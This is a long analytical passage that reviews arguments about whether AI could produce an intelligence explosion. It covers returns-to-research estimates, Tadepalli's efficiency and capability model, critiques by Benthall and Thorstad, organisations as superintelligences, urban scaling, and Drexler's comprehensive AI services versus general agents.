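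Training time is another obstacle, because a new model can take months to train. Eth and Davidson suggest developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. If methods became 30 times as efficient, a laboratory could cut a two-month run to about three weeks and still have a tenfold gain for improving the model. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it. Chan and colleagues are less sure how much such workarounds can help, and say direct evidence is lacking.

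Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) give central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. Using this work, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if r stayed at these levels after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared. In the simple series above, the pace rises tenfold after 8.3 first-doubling times if r is 1.2, but after only 3.2 if r is 1.9. Chan and colleagues also judge that the help laboratories now get from AI is still below the level needed to start an explosion, though probably approaching it.

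### Why more copies may not be enough

Measuring research effort as a single number, as is usual, assumes that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. The economist Karthik Tadepalli thinks this is implausible for AI research. He points out that it would mean some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

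In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is the amount of research output that a unit of compute produces on those tasks. If AI gets better at a task it can already do, he counts that as efficiency, because he assumes that doing a given task better is interchangeable with doing it using less compute.

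In his model, a laboratory needs all its research tasks done, and a surplus of one kind of work only partly makes up for a shortage of another. Let L be the number of human researchers, X the AI workforce measured in human equivalents, and α the share of tasks that AI can do. The number σ, between zero and one, says how easily work on one task substitutes for work on another. The laboratory's research capacity, R, then has two ceilings:

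R ≤ L + X

R ≤ L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Suppose a laboratory employs 1,000 people and σ is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses. If its AI workforce equals a million people but can do only half the tasks, the second ceiling limits the laboratory to the output of about 5,900 researchers, because its 1,000 people have to do the other half. With efficiency gains alone, the human tasks eventually hold up the rest of the work. If the AI can instead do 99 per cent of the tasks but the workforce equals only 10,000 people, the first ceiling limits the laboratory to the output of 11,000 researchers. Capability gains alone spread the same AI workforce over more and more tasks.

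Tadepalli then lets research raise the level of AI technology, A, which in turn raises both capability and efficiency:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1 − β)

1 − α = A^(−μ)

X = c · Z · A^η

Here Z is the fixed stock of compute that runs the AI researchers, and δ and c are constants. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. λ is one if parallel researchers never duplicate each other's work, and less than one if they do. A larger η means efficiency rises faster as technology advances, and a larger μ means the human share of tasks shrinks faster.

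In the long run, R grows in proportion to either A^η or A^(μ/(1 − σ)), whichever is slower. The proportional growth rate of A is δ · R^λ · A^(−β), so it keeps rising only if λ times the slower exponent is greater than β. An explosion therefore requires both

efficiency returns = λη / β > 1

and

capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β) > 1

The efficiency returns are Eth and Davidson's r, applied to the compute needed to run AI rather than to train it. In this model, humans always do some share of the tasks, but an explosion is still possible if that share shrinks fast enough.

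### Tadepalli's estimates

Nobody can observe A directly, but over a period of steady growth both conditions reduce to ratios of measurable growth rates. Efficiency returns equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labour.

For capability, Tadepalli uses the time horizons that METR measures. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs for it, that the model completes half the time. He assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer, and that the share of working hours spent on very long tasks falls off as a power of their length. If that power is k, the capability returns are

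k · s · (growth of the time horizon) / ((1 − σ) · (growth of research labour))

where s is the share of horizon growth that comes from better software and not from more training compute. With k at 1.31, every doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that people still do.

| Input | Baseline | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency on fixed tasks | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | Four estimates of the fall in compute needed for a fixed result |
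| Growth of research labour | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | Staff numbers at leading laboratories |
| Growth of the time horizon | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | METR's tests of models since 2023 |
| Software's share of horizon growth, s | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | A division of progress between algorithms and training compute |
| Fall-off of long tasks, k | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | Human completion times on 96 of METR's tasks |
| Substitution between tasks, σ | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | Values from models of AI and economic growth |

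The growth rates are logarithmic rates per year, so the rate of 0.92 for efficiency means growth of about 2.5-fold a year, the rate of 0.86 for research labour about 2.4-fold, and the rate of 1.93 for the time horizon almost sevenfold.

At the baseline, the efficiency returns are 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07 and the capability returns are 3.45. Both conditions hold, although the first barely does. Tadepalli then drew the six inputs at random from their ranges 200,000 times. The efficiency returns had a median of 1.07 and a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The capability returns had a median of 2.01 and an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. Their median was well below the baseline largely because the ranges for k and σ extend much further below their baseline values than above them.

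Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws. In another 37 per cent efficiency alone was too slow, in 7 per cent capability alone was too slow, and in the remaining 7 per cent both were. The 49 per cent is the share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence. He says it is not the probability of an explosion, and he does not think such noisy historical data can support a precise probability. He has more confidence in the finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it gave the lower returns in 80 per cent of draws.

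The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency is improving. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth exploded, while 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest growth did. The four estimates of this growth behind the baseline disagree widely. Tadepalli gives half the weight to a rate of 1.17, which other researchers inferred from falling prices for openly available models. Used alone, that rate would put the efficiency returns at 1.36. The lowest estimate, 0.09, comes from an experiment with older model designs and counts only improvements that help equally at every scale. Used alone, it would put the returns at about 0.1. The baseline efficiency returns also fall to 0.8 if the measure of research effort includes compute for experiments, since effort then grows at 1.15 a year.

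Efficiency returns of 1.07 would also accelerate growth only very gradually. If these returns applied from the start, each doubling would take about 4 per cent less time than the last, and ten doublings would take 8.2 times as long as the first, compared with 10 times under steady exponential growth. Observers might need years to distinguish this from exponential growth. Tadepalli's conditions determine whether growth eventually accelerates, but a sudden takeoff also requires the early doublings to be short.

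His model leaves out the compute that laboratories need for experiments, which may be one of the largest obstacles to faster progress. It also leaves out some ways progress could speed up. If AI became far better than any person at choosing which research to pursue, the model would treat this only as higher efficiency on one task. The model also never allows full automation, so it cannot describe a laboratory that no longer needs people.

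Tadepalli compares his efficiency returns with earlier estimates of r by Eth and Davidson, by Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025), by Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024), and by Ho and Whitfill.

| Estimate | Central value | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Efficiency growth over growth in laboratory staff |
| Eth and Davidson | none given | 1–4 | Several fields |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Computer vision |
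| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Computer chess |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Language models |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Computer vision |

Most of the central values are above one, but only Ho and Whitfill's range for language models is entirely above one. The estimates are not independent, since several draw on the same fields. All of them come from years when computing power was growing, so Eth and Davidson's downward correction for fixed hardware applies to the others too.

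### Could recalcitrance rise too fast?

Benthall complained that Bostrom never considered recalcitrance that rises with intelligence. He worked out a case in which it does so in a straight line:

dI/dt = (aI + b) / (cI + d)

with all four constants positive. As intelligence, I, grows, b and d matter less and less, and the rate of growth approaches a/c. Intelligence then rises steadily with no explosion. In the invented example used earlier to illustrate Bostrom's equation, recalcitrance stayed constant and intelligence climbed from 1 to 100 in about twenty-four years. If recalcitrance instead rises in step with optimisation power, so that the two are always equal, intelligence gains one unit a year and the climb takes ninety-nine years.

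Benthall's case can be put in terms of r if *I* stands for the amount of research a system can do. Under straight-line growth, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, which happens when r is 0.5. The technologist Ramez Naam, quoted in the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*, supposed that a mind twice as intelligent might be four times as hard to create, which also gives an r of 0.5. The essay replies that formal difficulty often matters little in practice because programs can settle for approximate answers. It gives the example of chess and Go, which are formally very hard but which machines play better than people. An r of 0.5 is at the bottom of Eth and Davidson's range for fixed hardware and just inside Tadepalli's interval. The evidence therefore does not exclude Benthall's case, but most estimates of r are higher.

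Benthall also argued that AI cannot do much to improve its own powers of prediction, on which many other skills depend. He described prediction with Bayes' rule, which gives the revised probability of a hypothesis when new data arrive. A system can make this calculation more accurate only until it is exact, and faster only up to the limit of its hardware. It cannot improve its prior beliefs by reasoning alone, because these are by definition the beliefs it held before it saw any data. The only other way to improve its predictions is to gather better data, and for that it depends on the outside world.

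When Benthall posted the paper on LessWrong, readers objected that a limit matters only if it is close. They said that recalcitrance would have to rise at least in proportion to intelligence just above human ability to prevent an explosion, and that he had not shown that it does. One reader added that clever reasoners differ from others mainly in how well they approximate when data and memory are scarce, and that a system can learn good priors from experience. The reader also said that an AI with internet access would have far more data than it could process in a reasonable time. Benthall wrote that his argument was not decisive.

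The argument about data has held up better than the others. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly replaced this text by letting models attempt problems and learn from their successes. This method suits AI research because a program can quickly test whether a change makes training more efficient. It suits biology less because experiments on living things are slow and expensive. A shortage of data might therefore allow software research to accelerate but limit what the resulting AI can do in other fields.

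### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate through several orders of magnitude. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) calls this an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence, and he finds the evidence offered by its leading philosophical defenders weak.

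David Chalmers held that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He pointed to Alan Turing, who was only somewhat more able than the average person but helped to design the computer. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the start of the field, before researchers had made the easy discoveries. He also argues that the example confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but designed nothing similar.

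Thorstad uses the history of computer chips to argue against Bostrom. Bostrom modelled an explosion by assuming that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, so that each doubling of intelligence takes no more work than the last. He supported this by imagining that a system's capacity doubles every eighteen months under roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law and software progress. But the research effort needed to sustain Moore's law rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

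Thorstad is right about Bostrom's assumption, but his figures are weaker evidence against an explosion than he supposes. At one doubling every two years, chip power doubled about 21 times in that period, while yearly research effort doubled about four times. That gives an r of about 5, far above the threshold. Eth and Davidson report similar values for hardware, about 7 for computing in general and 5 for graphics chips, though they think these may be somewhat too high. Ideas became harder to find, but slowly enough that progress would have kept accelerating if the number of researchers had grown in step with chip power.

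Thorstad also argues that one bottleneck is enough to slow growth. If nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process runs only ten times as fast. Tadepalli's second ceiling gives the same tenfold limit when α is 0.9 and σ is zero, meaning that extra work on one task cannot make up for a shortage of work on another. With σ at 0.61, the limit is about 370-fold. Both limits rise as AI takes over more of the remaining tasks, so the outcome of the dispute depends on how fast that happens. Many of Thorstad's other bottlenecks, such as mines, factories and electricity, limit the growth of hardware. They limit how far a software explosion can go but do not prevent one, because a software explosion by definition uses no additional chips.

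His argument that intelligence grows more slowly than the quantities behind it is harder to answer. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. This pattern is partly due to the choice of scale. Chess ratings, for instance, are logarithmic, so a linear rise in rating means an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

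Eth and Davidson's loop can also run without such a rise in intelligence, because doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers even if none of them becomes cleverer. But further progress may eventually depend on researchers like Radford, and extra copies of a weaker one would then add little. Tadepalli's model does not resolve this question, because he treats better work on a task as equivalent to cheaper work.

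Thorstad's broadest warning is against assuming that a rapid trend will last. A well-known 1960 study fitted world population growth to a curve like the one for r above one, and found that the population would become infinite in 2026. The curve described the past well, and population kept rising quickly, from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. Growth then slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Estimates of r face the same difficulty, because they come from about a decade of software research during which computing power was growing, while an explosion would need r to stay above one through many further doublings on fixed hardware.

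## The view that organisations are already superhuman intelligences

Organisations were improving themselves long before anyone wrote AI software. Benthall drew on this in a 2012 LessWrong post, *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*. He was answering Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of MIRI, who argued that human-level AI might lead fairly rapidly to systems far more capable than "biological humanity as a whole" (Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012). Benthall did not dispute their logic, but he thought the world was probably already full of superhuman intelligences and that people should worry more about those.

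### Benthall's premises

Benthall's first premise is that organisations pursue goals. Economists routinely model firms as if they had preferences, and firms are good at satisfying them. This model is a simplification, since a company's managers, staff and shareholders want different things, but economists simplify individual people in the same way.

His second premise is that an organisation includes its computers, so the size of its members' brains does not limit its thinking power. A firm can rent more computing power whenever it can pay for it. His third premise is that people should judge an organisation's intelligence only by the skills its goals require. An oil company is no less intelligent for being unable to compose music, and it is far better than any individual at finding and drilling for oil.

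The last premise is that organisations spend money to become more capable. They hire analysts, buy software and sometimes pay for AI research. In the comments, Benthall gave the example of an organisation that improves its issue tracker, the program it uses to record faults and tasks. A better tracker speeds up the organisation's later work, including further improvements to the tracker.

If all this is true, self-improving intelligence beyond the human level is old and common, and it has not caused an intelligence explosion. But Benthall did not measure how much organisations gain each time they reinvest. The world's productivity grows by about 2 per cent a year, roughly the rate Bostrom had in mind, and so doubles every thirty-five years. AI software could improve itself in the same circular way but double its productivity every few months.

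### Markets, ministries and machines

The economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research made a broader version of the claim in a November 2025 talk. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, because they can do things that people cannot do alone.

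One of Benthall's examples was kaizen, the Japanese system of continuous improvement in factories. After the Second World War, managers gave workers selected information about the whole production process and their part in it, and the workers used it to improve their own step. Nobody can teach every worker everything about building a car, so managers had to guess which information mattered most. The factories became more capable although their workers were no cleverer. This supports Benthall's claim that organisations improve themselves. It also suggests that they improve slowly because people have to learn each new way of working.

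Weyl's standard for superintelligence is much lower than Bostrom's. Weyl cares more about whether a system monitors its own functioning and responds to new information than about whether it can do the tasks people do. A corporation can meet this standard and still be worse than a person at a lot of intellectual work, so much of the disagreement over whether corporations are superintelligent is about what the word means.

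Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, makes a more detailed comparison in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (Danzig, 2022). He describes all three as inventions that make up for how little data one human mind can handle. Each reduces the world to standard inputs, such as digits, entries on forms or prices, and finds patterns in them without identifying their causes. A market can raise the price of wheat even though no trader knows all the reasons. DeLong (2025), in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, similarly calls markets, bureaucracies and democracies "slow-AI" systems.

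Danzig wrote ten months before ChatGPT appeared, and his view that machines can only find correlations is more contested now. His history is more useful for judging how fast AI might develop. He cites the economic historian Robert Heilbroner, who thought the market system took from the thirteenth century until well into the nineteenth to become established. Societies also took centuries to develop ways to control markets and bureaucracies. Danzig accepts that AI resembles these older institutions, but he expects it to spread and change much faster, which would leave less time to react. He thinks machines are changing fastest and people slowest, with markets and bureaucracies in between.

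Later writers have put language models in the same category. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* compares them with markets and state bureaucracies, which also let people reorganise information that others have produced. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology* combines this comparison with scepticism about stories of runaway machines. But systems that do similar work can improve at very different rates, and a model that does AI research, unlike a market, helps to design its successor.

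### Breadth and brilliance

In a conversation with Benthall, Muehlhauser defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in a wide range of environments, and he thought organisations lacked this breadth. They may be better than most people at digging oil wells, but they are not usually the best at music, mathematics or writing novels. Because they consist of people, they also share people's errors of reasoning and rely on brains that have to fit inside a skull, while an AI could be the size of a warehouse.

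Benthall replied that many organisations already have warehouses full of computers. In the discussion of his post, someone asked what an organisation would do if it needed a better flute-player than the average person, and the answer was that it would hire one. An organisation that hires enough people can cover almost any skill, but it will play the flute only as well as the person it hired.

Robert Miles, a computer scientist who makes videos about AI safety, based his reply on this limit. A company can design a better rocket than any one engineer because it can divide the work among specialists in engines, aerodynamics, structures and electronics. Some tasks can't be divided this way. A company that had to win at the strategy game StarCraft would hire the best player it could find and play at that person's level. A team of fairly good players sharing control of one army would lose to one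 very good player.

Groups can also collect ideas from their members and keep the best. Miles modelled this by drawing the quality of each person's idea from a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20. The best idea then has an average quality of about 111 in a group of two, 131 in a group of ten, 150 in a group of a hundred and 165 in a group of a thousand. Miles reported smaller gains, reaching about 135 with a thousand people, which would fit a standard deviation about half as large. In either case, each tenfold increase in people adds less than the one before, and the group can only choose among ideas that some member has had.

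Miles pointed out that even this model overstates what companies can do. Colleagues often have the same ideas, and the people in charge have to recognise the best one. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, helped by a move that an expert commentator at first took for a mistake. A company of Go players would probably have rejected that move if anyone had suggested it.

In experiments, small groups mostly outperform individuals. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* describes seven studies. In one from 1932, groups of four solved logical and verbal problems much more often than individuals, and members usually caught each other's errors rather than their own. In a 1952 study of the game twenty questions, pairs and groups of four did better than individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs. A 2010 study found that a group's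 success across different tasks depended more on how well its members coordinated than on their average or highest intelligence. None of these experiments tested anything like a company with thousands of staff.

A comment on the same page proposes a stricter test. If an amateur chess player thinks a strong program has made a mistake, they should assume that the program is right. Nobody should trust a company that much, because share prices often rise as soon as a firm dismisses its chief executive or abandons a policy that many outsiders had long thought mistaken. Companies therefore fail this test even when judged by their own goals, as Benthall wanted.

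### Kasparov against the World

Both sides can find support in a 1999 chess game that Garry Kasparov, the world champion, played on the internet against a "World Team" whose moves anyone could vote on. Because Kasparov won, Miles used the game as evidence of how badly people combine their intelligence for such tasks. The physicist Michael Nielsen drew the opposite lesson from how close the game was, arguing in *Kasparov versus the world* that the team played far better than anyone could have expected from its members.

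About 50,000 people from more than 75 countries took part, at a pace of one move a day. Many were weak players, and once 2.4 per cent of the votes were for illegal moves. Microsoft, which hosted the game, appointed four strong teenage players as advisers. One of them, the fifteen-year-old American Irina Krush, spent much of her time on the team's public forum. She built a tree of possible moves and replies, with the best arguments for and against each, so that voters did not waste time on lines that others had already refuted. Stronger players began to send her their ideas.

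On move 10 the team played a move suggested by Krush that was new to chess, and it followed her advice on every move from then until move 50. Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game. Krush and a colleague later used a computer to prove that the position after move 50 was a draw with best play. On move 54, another adviser recommended a move that would have kept the draw, but the voters chose Krush's suggestion, which lost. The team had a good enough idea but failed to recognise it, as one would expect from Miles's argument.

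It is hard to tell how much the crowd contributed, because nobody tested how well one strong player would have done alone with the same time and equipment. A strong player commenting on Nielsen's essay thought that Krush and one Russian grandmaster had done nearly all the useful work. He put Kasparov 300 to 400 rating points above Krush, a gap at which Kasparov would normally score about 85 to 91 per cent against her. But with a day for each move, anyone can consult books and try variations on a board, which removes much of a champion's advantage. The commenter would have bet on three weaker grandmasters analysing together to beat Kasparov at that pace. Nielsen replied that Krush herself credited suggestions from many people. Kasparov also had advisers and computers, and he could read his opponents' discussions.

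The game is better evidence that coordination helps. In 1996 the former champion Anatoly Karpov easily beat an earlier team of internet voters, who had no comparable system for sharing analysis. Two games are weak evidence, but they fit the 2010 finding about small groups. A developer running many copies of an AI might likewise get much more from them by organising them better, even without changing the model.

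### How cities and companies scale

The physicist Geoffrey West and his colleagues looked at much larger groups. They asked how a city's output changes with its population, using the equation

Y = Y₀ · N^β

where N is the number of people, Y is the total of something they produce or use, and Y₀ is a constant. If β is above one, growth is superlinear and the amount per person rises as the group grows. If β is below one, growth is sublinear and the amount per person falls. Doubling the population multiplies the total by 2^β.

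| β | Total after size doubles | Amount per person after size doubles | Amount per person after size grows a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1.80 times | 10% lower | half |
| 1 | 2 times | unchanged | unchanged |
| 1.15 | 2.22 times | 11% higher | double |

In a 2007 paper, Luís Bettencourt, West and colleagues applied the equation to cities in the United States, Germany and China. They found that road surface grows more slowly than population, housing grows in step with it, and income and patents grow faster, as *A synergetic perspective on urban scaling, urban regulatory focus and their interrelations* explains. *Universities Scale Like Cities* gives an exponent of about 1.15 for economic output and innovation. Under the equation, that means a gain of 11 per cent per person each time the population doubles, though researchers often describe it as 15 per cent. *Urban scaling and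 the regional divide* reports similar results for 75 Swedish labour markets in 2012, with exponents of about 1.20 for company turnover and 1.13 for property tax.

West and Bettencourt also bought data on more than 23,000 publicly traded companies and found the opposite pattern. According to a 2010 New York Times Magazine article quoted in a comment on Benthall's post, profit per employee fell as companies grew, because the burdens of bureaucracy almost always outweighed the savings of scale. The article put the average life of a modern corporation at 40 to 50 years, whereas cities can survive even a nuclear bomb, as Hiroshima did. The commenter took this as a reason to think organisations are a poor guide to AI.

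The number of possible contacts between people may help explain both results. A group of N people contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so ten people form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. *On Scaling of Scientific Knowledge Production in U.S. Metropolitan Areas* describes the theory that cities produce extra output because possible interactions grow in this way. City-dwellers can ignore any contact that does not help them, but a company has to pay managers to keep many of its contacts working, so the same growth can raise its costs.

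However, profit per employee is a poor measure of intelligence. A supermarket chain has more staff and less profit per head than a small investment fund, mainly because of the business it is in. *Universities Scale Like Cities* also suggests that sublinear growth does not hold for all organisations. The city results need caution too, because most come from comparing large and small cities at one time, and *On the relation between transversal and longitudinal scaling in cities* treats the growth of a single city over time as a separate matter. Large cities may look more productive partly because ambitious people move there.

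If these exponents did apply to growth over time, they would affect its speed. Suppose a group uses a fixed share of its output to add members, so that

dN/dt = a · N^β

with a constant. Each doubling then takes 2^(1 − β) times as long as the last. With β at 1.15, each takes about 10 per cent less time, as it would in software research with r, the returns to research, at 1.18. With β at 0.85, each takes about 11 per cent longer, which corresponds to an r of 0.87. Small differences in how well a group scales could therefore decide whether its growth speeds up or slows down. No real city follows the accelerating curve for long, because it needs food, land and people from outside.

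### Would copies of an AI do better?

Some of the problems that hold companies back would be much smaller for copies of an AI. A company has to recruit and train every employee, and commenters on Benthall's post noted that people forget instructions, lie to each other and sometimes steal. A developer can start a trained copy immediately and give it another copy's full records.

The same commenters disagreed about whether large computer systems suffer from diminishing returns. One thought that the overhead of coordination must eventually outgrow the benefit of adding processors. Another replied that engineers can design systems whose total communication overhead grows only in proportion to n log n, where n is the number of machines. Going from one million machines to two million would then raise the overhead per machine by only about 5 per cent. The system that matches internet names to addresses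 works this way because machines can handle different parts of the data separately, but the second commenter admitted that many other calculations are hard to divide. Even perfectly organised machines must also wait for signals, which cannot travel faster than light.

Miles's model can also show how much shared gaps in knowledge limit the copies. If three quarters of the variation in the quality of ideas is common to all copies, the best idea from a thousand copies averages about 132, compared with 165 from a thousand independent people. The best idea from a million copies averages about 149, slightly less than the best from a hundred independent people. Developers could reduce this problem by giving the copies different training or information, but making more identical copies would help very little.

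A developer can replace every copy with a better AI model instead of adding more copies. In Miles's model, raising the average quality of ideas from 100 to 150 would help a single copy as much as choosing the best of a hundred independent ideas, and every copy would improve at once. A company can hire better people and train its existing staff, but it cannot give everyone the abilities of its best engineer.

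### From organisations to takeoff speed

The history of organisations is good evidence against the argument that AI will take off suddenly because it can improve itself. For centuries, firms have had the ability, the money and strong reasons to improve themselves, and they have done so gradually. Anyone who expects AI to be different has to show that its returns from self-improvement are higher or its rounds of improvement much shorter.

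However, diminishing returns alone do not make progress slow. A commenter on Benthall's post pointed out that people have faced them for centuries and in that time have achieved more than ever before. To a hunter-gatherer, modern society might already look like the result of an explosion, though one that took thousands of years.

Another commenter argued that if organisations could easily become much more powerful, they would have done so already. A sudden change would therefore need a new cause, they said, and becoming completely digital might be one. A third replied that organisations had been going digital for decades with only gradual effects, because computers replace one function at a time. This reply is persuasive while people still do the work that limits how fast an organisation can operate, but much weaker once AI can do nearly all of that work, as in an automated firm.

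Benthall's definition of an organisation includes its computers, which also limits what the analogy can rule out. A software intelligence explosion in an AI laboratory's data centre would be an intelligence explosion in an organisation. Earlier organisations are a poor guide to how quickly that could happen, because people did most of the thinking in them and research could not double the speed of a human brain.

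## The view that specialised systems and automated firms will lead the way

AI could take over the thinking inside organisations without one general program doing all of it. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that many bounded systems could together do everything people expect of general AI. He called this "comprehensive AI services". A service is a task that a system performs for a client, such as translating a document, designing an aircraft or checking software for security holes. The client can be a person or another program, so a large service can call on many smaller ones.

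### General AI as a set of services

The collection becomes general because one of its services is to develop new services. When a customer wants something that no existing system can do, the development services work out what the customer means, design and train a suitable system, test it, and improve it once it is in use. In Drexler's terms, a world with fully comprehensive services already has general AI, even if no single system can do everything.

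He argues that AI will take over AI research because, if it can gradually automate any human task, it can gradually automate the tasks of AI research too. These tasks include inventing training methods, writing tests, searching for better network designs and designing chips, and none of them requires universal competence. By 2017 researchers had programs that searched for better training rules and network designs, but people still had to define what the programs searched through. In a fully automated version, one system might design a component, another test it, and a third build it into the next generation of AI. The technology as a whole would then improve itself without any program needing to rewrite its own code.

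Drexler pointed out that developers already separate learning from doing. A person learns and acts with the same brain, but a maker of self-driving cars can pool the experience of its whole fleet, perhaps millions of miles a day, train a better driving system centrally and send it to every car. No car needs to be able to improve itself. Similarly, a translation system might benefit from knowing a lot about physics, history and psychology, but it doesn't need the skills of an AI developer.

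Drexler thought progress could still be fast. He called automated research the most direct path to an intelligence explosion and saw no obvious limit to its pace. He thought people would still guide product development, since somebody has to say what a product is for, but that basic research could run fast with little human involvement. He expected the services to appear step by step, without any technological break, so general AI would arrive gradually, but ability could still increase very quickly afterwards.

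He also expected self-rewriting agents to come late, because anyone able to build one would already have tools that could speed up ordinary AI research, and good reason to use them for that first. By then the agent would be surrounded by services of similar ability, so its lead would be much smaller than that of the lone superintelligence in Bostrom's scenarios. Drexler thought someone would probably build one anyway unless others actively prevented it.

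### The reply from general agents

*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a blog post written after several conversations with Drexler, treats his ideas as important but questions many of his conclusions.

Critics mainly doubted that a collection of tools could compete with one integrated agent. Suppose a company offers spoken translation by linking three services, which turn speech into text, translate the text and read out the result. The first service passes on only the words, so the tone that showed the speaker was being sarcastic is lost before translation. Each extra hand-off can lose more information. A single system trained on the whole task can keep whatever turns out to be useful.

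Each new task also requires someone or something to combine the services, and doing that well takes a broad understanding of the world, so the combiner may turn out to be a general agent that uses tools. Drexler's services would be hard to combine into a competitive system if each were narrow, but if they were broad and powerful, they would start to resemble the general agents they were supposed to replace.

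Drexler answered that coordinating other services is itself a service, which can consist of smaller ones. He also argued that putting every function inside one agent hides the complexity without removing it, because an agent that designs aircraft still has to handle aerodynamics, structures and engines, and its developers still have to give it those abilities. These answers work if difficult tasks divide cleanly into parts, but they work less well for tasks such as running a company, where a decision about one product can depend on a lawsuit, a rival's plans and the mood of the staff.

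Critics pointed out that the only known general intelligence belongs to individuals who pursue open-ended goals. Defenders replied that engineers have always built complicated machines from specialised parts. Neither precedent settles much, because evolution could not divide one animal's abilities among separate machines, and engineers had never built a general intelligence.

Drexler expected breadth to come from combining specialised systems, but a single language model can now translate, summarise, write programs and answer medical questions. Developers build the broad model first, then specialise it through further training or instructions. This weakens Drexler's case by making it harder to argue that an integrated general system must be more difficult to build than a set of services.

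The same models now work as agents that plan a task, use other programs and check the results. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), gives the example of AI converting Bun, a software project of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. A general model can move between the planning, writing, testing and correcting that such a job involves, whereas Drexler's scheme would need a service for each and another to coordinate them.

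Today's agents still fit his account in other ways. Most models stay fixed while people use them, and developers train the successor in a separate process. General agents also hand some work to specialised software. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins far better than people can, and a general agent that needed a protein's shape would do better to run such a program than to reason the answer out. Where a specialised model with a tenth as many parameters is good enough, the same chips can also do about ten times as much work.

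The evidence so far favours general agents that call on specialised tools over collections of specialised tools without a general agent. Drexler was more accurate about how AI would improve, through many separate research tasks, than about what it would consist of.

### Superintelligence from groups of agents

Genewein and colleagues consider what could happen once individual agents reach human level. They count a system as superintelligent only if it outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time. Since the benchmark is a large organisation, an organisation of AI agents is an obvious candidate to meet it.

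Delegation is the simplest way for a group to do more than any member could alone. An agent splits a problem into parts and gives each part to the agent best equipped for it. This also gets round the limit on how much text a single model can consider at once. One agent may be unable to consider the whole of a huge program, but a group can manage if each member knows its own part and how that part connects to the rest. The group might then become what philosophers call a group agent, with beliefs and aims of its own. An automated company could pursue a strategy that none of its agents had chosen or fully understood.

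Agents could coordinate through a market, bidding for work in auctions, and prices would show which skills were scarce. Genewein and colleagues draw on research by Nenad Tomašev and others into "virtual agent economies". Like human markets, such an economy could solve problems without any participant understanding the whole, but it could do so at the speed of software.

Alternatively, a central agent could direct the others. Human organisations need many layers of management because people communicate slowly. If each manager can supervise eight people, a company with 200,000 employees needs six levels below its chief executive, and information can get lost at every level. An AI chief executive could in some sense talk to every worker directly. Genewein and colleagues think agents may use both forms of organisation, so the useful question is which form will suit which situation.

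Besides self-improvement through better code and a growing store of knowledge, they describe a "cooperative" kind, in which a group divides its work more efficiently and reinvests what it saves. Other people's specialised work gave Albert Einstein the time to work out general relativity, which he could not have done if he had needed to spend his days farming or hunting, even with every physics book at hand.

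In an invented example of this reinvestment, a fixed amount of computing runs 1,000 agents. By specialising, they do the same work with a fifth less computing, which leaves enough to run another 250 agents. The larger group has room for narrower specialists, such as an agent that only checks one kind of calculation, and they could save more computing. If every round saves another fifth, the group is more than nine times its original size after ten rounds, but if each saving is only half as large as the last, the group never grows beyond about one and a half times that size.

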